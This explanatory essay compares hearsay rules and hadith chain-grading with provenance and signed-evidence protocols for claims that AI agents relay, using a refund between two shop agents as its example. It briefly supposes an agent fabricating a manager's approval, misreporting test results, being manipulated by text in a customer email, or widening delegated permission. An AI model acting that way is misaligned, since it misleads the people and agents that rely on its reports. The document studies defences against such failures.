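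AI chains can also hide that a claim passed through more than one speaker, a problem Rule 805 does not anticipate. A lawyer can demand a reason to trust each speaker only if she knows there was more than one. In the library experiment, quotations were among the first details lost, and hardly any readers could say who had opposed the plan. "Almond butter batch 114 contains peanut" likewise reads like a laboratory result, so the manager cannot tell from it that there is a customer to telephone.

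Even if all six hops relayed the customer's claim accurately, the claim could still be wrong. Hearsay law usually requires the original speaker to have firsthand knowledge, and nobody later in the chain can supply it. If the customer had only read a rumor online, the kitchen would receive the same rumor. The manager can read the supplier's email to learn what the supplier said, but needs the test due on Friday to find out what is in the jar.

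## The record a relayed claim should carry

The kitchen manager can read the supplier's email only if she knows it exists, and the last agent's message did not mention it. Provenance is the record of where a claim came from, what supports it, and who or what has handled it. It should let her find the original source, distinguish what someone observed from what someone inferred, see each hop, and check the claim against an independent record, meaning one not made by the agent whose claim it supports.

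Suppose an online shop uses two AI agents. Agent A deals with customers, and agent B makes payments. A asks B to refund $120 on order 81. A also says that Alice, a manager, approved refunds of up to $200 for this order, and that the tests of the refund software passed. B saw neither the approval nor the tests. If A had misread a failed test, or text in a customer's email had manipulated A, B would receive the same message.

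### Eight fields

The following fields would probably be enough for most relayed claims.

| Field | Question it answers | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | What exactly did the source state, and how confidently? | Alice's approval as she gave it; the test program's output |
| Source | Who or what observed this, and how can someone reach them? | Alice's staff account; the machine that ran the tests |
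| Basis | Did the source observe it, hear it or infer it? | "The tests passed" is an observation; "the software works" would be an inference |
| Times | When did it happen, and when did the source report it? | The tests may have passed before the latest change to the code |
| Hops | Who or what handled the claim, and did each one copy, shorten or interpret it? | Agent A, with its model version and instructions |
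| Independent record | Where can B check this without relying on A? | The approval system's entry; the test machine's log |
| Result of checking | Has anyone checked the claim, and against what? | Supported, contradicted or unchecked |
| Limits of any permission | What does it allow, until when, and may the holder pass it on? | Up to $200, on order 81, for one hour, and no |

The independent record matters most because A could fill in all the other fields itself. An agent that invents an approval can also invent a time and a staff account. Cao and Dou's structured record kept claims almost unchanged over five hops, but the agents carried that record themselves and sometimes damaged it. Someone other than the agents therefore needs to keep the evidence.

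### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

*PCM* (Ghosh, October 2026) proposes a way to do this with a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages, and the refund is its main example. Many agents already communicate through Google's A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol, which can be combined with checks on who sent a message. These checks do not help B much, because B has reason to doubt A itself, and A can easily sign a false message.

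Ghosh's protocol would handle the refund in six steps:

1. Before A uses a tool, it sends the request to a signer, a separate service that holds all the cryptographic keys. The signer applies the shop's policy and records its decision.
2. If the policy requires a person's approval, the signer asks Alice and records her answer. She approves exact terms, such as refunds on order 81 of up to $200 for one hour.
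3. An executor, which is a program outside A's control, runs the tests and reports the result to the signer directly.
4. The signer adds each record to a log that A cannot write to.
5. A attaches the relevant records to its message to B, and the signer signs the whole message.
6. B checks the signatures and records against keys it already trusts. It does not need to contact A or the signer.

The log uses a structure called a Merkle tree. A hash function turns any record into a short string, or hash, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different one. The signer hashes every record, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes those, and continues until one hash remains. It then signs that last hash. To show that a record is among the *n* in the log, A has to supply at most this many other hashes:

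log₂ *n*, rounded up

For a log of a million records, that is 20 hashes. B combines them with the hash of the record and checks whether the result matches the signed value. If anyone has altered the record, the result will not match.

B then gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is proven if a record that A did not write establishes it. It is unproven if A supplies no evidence, if the only evidence is A's own reports, however many there are, or if B cannot tell whether a record matches the claim. It has failed if it is malformed, if its evidence does not pass the checks, or if the evidence does not support it.

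B also gives a verdict on the message as a whole. In Ghosh's demonstration, B accepts the $120 request when A attaches proof of Alice's approval. When A adds, without evidence, that the tests passed, the verdict becomes "accept-unproven", meaning that B should treat the unproven part as A's word. B rejects a $500 request because it exceeds Alice's limit, and it rejects a message in which someone has changed an attached hash.

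A record that Alice clicked "approve" is not enough to prove that she approved the refund. Agents choose the names of their own actions, so A could give a harmless action a name that sounds like a refund and ask Alice to approve that. The protocol therefore requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the request she was answering, and the signer's decision about the underlying action. A separate check tests whether her approval covers the current request. Ghosh added it after an early version accepted a $5 approval as support for a $50 refund.

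The treatment of unproven claims resembles the residuum rule, under which an agency cannot base a finding on hearsay alone. B may read A's unsupported statement about the tests and use it as a reason to look for the test log, but should not pay out based on that statement alone.

### The benchmark and its author

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 were false. Some described events that never happened or misdescribed real ones, while others misused evidence or claimed more authority than anyone had given. Ghosh labeled each message by what had happened, not by what the software concluded.

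The protocol accepted 10 of the 712 false messages, or 1.4 percent. All ten relied on real but outdated events. In five, the sender cited a test pass from before a code change that made the tests fail. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that had since been replaced. Plain A2A accepted all 712. Ghosh also modeled six protocols already in use, which accepted between 504 and 712, and a combination of three of them, which accepted 365.

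The results can also be expressed as likelihood ratios, which show how much each verdict should change B's mind. The table compares the false messages with 83 honest ones that carried genuine evidence.

| Verdict on the message | Honest messages (83) | False messages (712) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 69 | 10 | 59 |
| Accept-unproven | 12 | 76 | 1.4 |
| Reject | 2 | 626 | 0.03 |

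An "accept" was about 59 times as likely for an honest message as for a false one. An "accept-unproven" was almost equally likely for either, so it gave B very little reason to believe or disbelieve the sender. Plain A2A accepts everything, so its ratio for acceptance is exactly 1.

These ratios depend on the mix of false messages, which Ghosh chose. The protocol accepted all ten messages that cited outdated events, so it would do no better than plain A2A against senders who always cited such events. Ghosh also designed the protocol, built the benchmark and modelled the rival protocols from their specifications, without running their software. Plain A2A's score was certain in advance because it does not check claims.

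In the benchmark's first run, the protocol did worse, accepting 23 of 687 false messages. Ghosh then fixed several faults and ran an enlarged version, so the final 1.4 percent partly reflects repairs to problems that the same benchmark had revealed. Even after the repairs, the protocol missed two targets that Ghosh had set beforehand, which were to accept no false messages and to prove at least 99 percent of honest claims that had proper evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims, failing on two honest reports of reaching a website that had returned "not found".

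An independent team testing with its own false messages might get quite different figures. The basic result is still believable because it follows from the design. A protocol that demands a record from elsewhere can often catch a lie that checking only the sender's identity would miss.

To guard against outdated events, B can refuse evidence older than a set limit, or older than the last change to the refund software. Ghosh has also designed an extension in which the sender must include every record of its own run since the event it cites. If A cited a pass at nine o'clock, B would then also see a failure at eleven in the same run.

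### Grading whoever passed the claim on

Proof-Carrying Messages can prove only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that a program connected to a particular address, and that it wrote a particular file. A computer system can record all four events as they happen. The protocol could not prove that a jar of almond butter contains peanut, or that an agent summarized a supplier's email fairly.

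*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, July 2026) proposes a framework that covers a wider range of claims. It adapts the methods Muslim scholars used to judge hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. After his death in 632, such reports passed from person to person, and some were mistaken or invented. Scholars came to require that each report carry its *isnad*, the full list of people who had passed it on. They also compiled assessments of those people's honesty and accuracy, a field called *rijal*.

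In the framework, a transmitter can be a source, a program that extracts text, a particular version of a model, or a person. Each gets one of four grades (reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected), and a separate grade for each subject, since a model that is good at history may be poor at physics. A new version of a model starts without a grade. The chain then takes the grade of its worst member:

grade of chain = min(*g*₁, *g*₂, …, *g*ₙ)

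If the agent that keeps the kitchen's stock records is weak at relaying safety warnings, the whole chain is weak, however good the other agents are. A chain with a missing step cannot rank above weak. Because models that rewrite text can sometimes repair an earlier error, Raja relaxes the rule slightly for them, but only with corroboration.

A second, independent chain can raise a claim's grade, but the framework limits how far. At least one supporting chain must meet a minimum standard, so weak chains alone cannot raise the grade. Two chains do not count as independent if they share a transmitter, a model family or an original source. Hadith scholars had the same concern about chains that seemed separate but all ran through one person.

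A claim that arrives through a reliable chain can still be wrong, so the system separately checks whether the claim agrees with its existing records, contradicts them, or cannot be verified. It then combines this result with its assessment of the chain. For example, if a reliable chain delivers a claim that contradicts the records, the system holds the claim for human review.

Taking the minimum ignores the length of the chain. In the five-hop calculation about Tom Reed's valve, every link was 95 percent accurate, so the minimum was also 95 percent, but only about 80 percent of claims would have arrived correct. Raja recognizes part of this problem and notes that a claim should get a lower grade if it passes twice through the same error-prone program, but the published software does not yet lower it.

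Raja tested the framework on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, using four simulated transmitters that corrupted between 1 and 18 percent of the claims they handled. The software had to infer each transmitter's grade from audits of a sample. It quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a transmitter it had graded as rejected. It graded three of the four transmitters roughly in line with their error rates, but never graded the worst one. Raja says this transmitter, a text-extraction program, appeared too rarely in the sample. That is puzzling, because Raja also reports assigning the two extraction programs to claims uniformly at random, so neither should have been rare.

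The framework also released few claims, at most 4.8 percent in the main comparison, mainly because its content check could not verify most ordinary prose. None of the released claims was corrupted, but a system that releases almost nothing can easily avoid errors. Raja acknowledges that this leaves the framework's advantage over current practice unproven. Corroboration worked in all 104 cases drawn from two independent textbooks, but Raja did not test it there on cases where it should have failed.

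Raja aptly describes Rule 805, which requires every layer of hearsay to qualify separately, as a legal version of the weakest-link principle. But the exceptions mostly concern the circumstances of a statement, not the speaker's record. A habitual liar's excited utterance fits the exception as well as an honest person's does. The opposing party can attack the liar's character under Rule 806, but this normally affects only how much weight the statement gets. Under the hadith method, her history would count before anyone considered what she said. Rule 805 also does not let a second chain make up for a defective one, although the residual exception allows judges to consider corroborating evidence.

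For AI agents, the hadith method has the better starting point. A court usually meets a witness once and knows little about her past accuracy, so it has to rely on general beliefs about excited or dying people. An online shop may have thousands of past messages from agent A to compare with what happened. As the ungraded transmitter in Raja's experiment shows, the shop should treat an agent without enough checked messages as a risk, not as an average performer.

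### Permission and reports of permission

A's two supporting claims differ in kind because Alice's words created the permission, while the test results do not depend on what anyone said about them. If Alice tells B, "You may refund up to $200 on order 81," B does not need to ask whether her sentence is true. Courts treat such words as acts, not hearsay, because their legal effect does not depend on anyone believing them.

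When A tells B that Alice approved a refund, that report can be false, out of date or too broad, and it does not by itself give B permission. B needs evidence that Alice gave the approval and that it covers this refund.

Rule 801(d)(2) has a similar safeguard for statements by someone who supposedly spoke for a party. The judge must consider the statement when deciding whether the speaker had authority to do so, but the statement alone cannot establish that authority, because anyone could then become a company's spokesman by claiming to be one.

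Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, leads to much the same result. It uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. When Claude directs other copies of itself as subagents, it acts as their principal. It should treat whatever they send back as information, not as instructions from a principal, and do the same with instructions inside an email or a search result.

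Suppose B is a Claude model that directs A as a subagent. A's message that Alice approved the refund would be information for B to weigh, and B could look for the approval record before paying. If A directs B instead, B would have more reason to follow A's request, but A's position would not make its report about Alice true, and A could not properly authorize more than the shop had allowed it to.

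Anthropic also wants Claude to be more careful with messages that would loosen its limits than with those that would tighten them. If text in a user's message is presented as coming from the business running the product, and nothing verifies this, Claude should normally trust it no more than it trusts the user. Claude can be less wary if following the text would make it more cautious. By the same reasoning, if A reported that Alice had withdrawn her approval, B could stop the refund without proof, because wrongly delaying a refund does the shop little harm, while money wrongly paid out may be hard to recover.

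The LessWrong post *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that the constitution hardly considers communication between AI agents. Its passages on subagents are short, and Anthropic expects to provide more guidance on such settings. A written principle also works only if the model follows it. In Ghosh's protocol, ordinary software compares the $120 request with Alice's limit, so a persuasive message to B's model cannot get around the limit, provided that the software can block the payment.

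Permission can also grow as agents pass it on. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* notes that people usually delegate only part of their authority, and warns that the delegated authority may expand along the way unless its limits are clear. One careless summary could turn "Alice approved refunds up to $200 on order 81" into "Alice approved refunds on order 81."

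Ghosh prevents this with signed permissions that an agent can narrow but not broaden when passing them on. If Alice had allowed A to pass hers on, A could have given another agent a limit of $150, but not $250 or a later expiry time. A person must approve the exact terms of the original permission, which lasts at most 24 hours. The protocol has no way to cancel a permission early, so if Alice changes her mind after ten minutes, B will keep accepting requests until the hour is up.

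Even a proven approval shows only that Alice agreed, not that the customer was owed a refund. She may have approved the request without reading it, as a busy doctor may sign an AI's draft of a medical note.

### Certificates in court

Courts can accept some records without a live witness. Rule 902 lists items that a party can authenticate on paper, and three of its provisions would apply if the shop and its customer went to court over the refund.

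| Provision | What a qualified person certifies | Possible use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 902(11) | The record meets the main conditions for business records | The shop routinely logs approvals when managers give them |
| Rule 902(13) | An electronic process or system that produces accurate results generated the record | The test machine produced this report and was working properly |
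| Rule 902(14) | The data are a true copy from a device, storage medium or file | The exhibit's hash matches that of the original log |

The last two provisions took effect in December 2017, partly to save parties the cost of bringing technicians to court for evidence that nobody seriously disputed. Both have the same notice and inspection requirements as Rule 902(11).

Certificates under these two provisions establish only that the item is authentic, whereas a certificate under Rule 902(11) also supports the business-records exception. In an example from the drafters' note to Rule 902(13), a certificate can show that a spreadsheet came from a particular computer, but the opponent may still argue that the information in the spreadsheet is unreliable.

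The same limit applies to Ghosh's protocol. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a record since the signer logged it, and a valid signature shows which signer vouched for it, but neither shows that the record was right. If A's false message that the tests passed is logged as A's own report, every later copy will have a matching hash. If the tests were badly designed, even an accurate record that they passed is weak evidence that the refund software works.

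The two approaches differ in who can be questioned about the record. A lawyer can ask the person who signed a certificate how she knows the system was working. B receives a verdict from software, so the shop should also name someone who can explain how it set up the signer and identify who could change its settings.

### Cost, privacy and whoever keeps the log

In Ghosh's tests, checking a message typically took about a thousandth of a second. A typical message with one proven claim was between 4 and 6 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times as large as the same message without proof, and the sender had to wait about a second for the log to catch up. The delay and added size matter little for a $120 refund. Setting up the system takes more work, because the shop has to send A's actions through the signer, run important tools through executors, and decide who may approve what.

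A business that cannot justify this can still keep the most useful parts of the record: a link to the original email or test log, the time, and the exact words. These take almost no effort to save and let a person check the claim later. The business could reserve signed evidence for payments above a certain amount or actions it cannot reverse.

A fuller record also exposes more about the people in it. In Ghosh's protocol, B learns Alice's name, the times of the disclosed events and the names of the tools that A used. That may be harmless if A and B belong to the same company, but less so if they don't. The protocol can hide the details of an action and let A reveal only those that a claim needs, but A cannot take back what it has revealed in a signed message. Outside commerce the problem can be more serious. A benefits agency that attaches every source's name to every claim might identify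 a neighbor who reported suspected fraud in confidence. The agency could keep the name in a restricted file and give the claimant the substance of the report, but she would then be less able to challenge it.

The hardest problem is trusting whoever keeps the log. Ghosh acknowledges that anyone who obtains the signer's key can forge messages, permissions and log records, since the current version uses one key for all three. Outside witnesses can reduce the danger to the log by countersigning it only if it is consistent with every earlier version they have seen, which makes it difficult to alter old entries unnoticed. But witnesses cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. In the Post Office scandal, such a log could have exposed changes to old entries in the branch accounts, but not a software bug that recorded the wrong amount in the first place.

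The shop probably runs the signer, so the log is independent of agent A, which is enough when the worry is that A made a mistake. But if a customer claims that the shop promised a refund and then deleted the approval, the shop's log is evidence from one side of the dispute, much like the railroad's accident statement in *Palmer*. The customer would have more reason to trust a log that an outside company keeps, or one with witnesses that the shop does not control.

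The best independent check on a single disputed approval may be a phone call to Alice. The caller should look up her number in the staff directory rather than take it from A's message.
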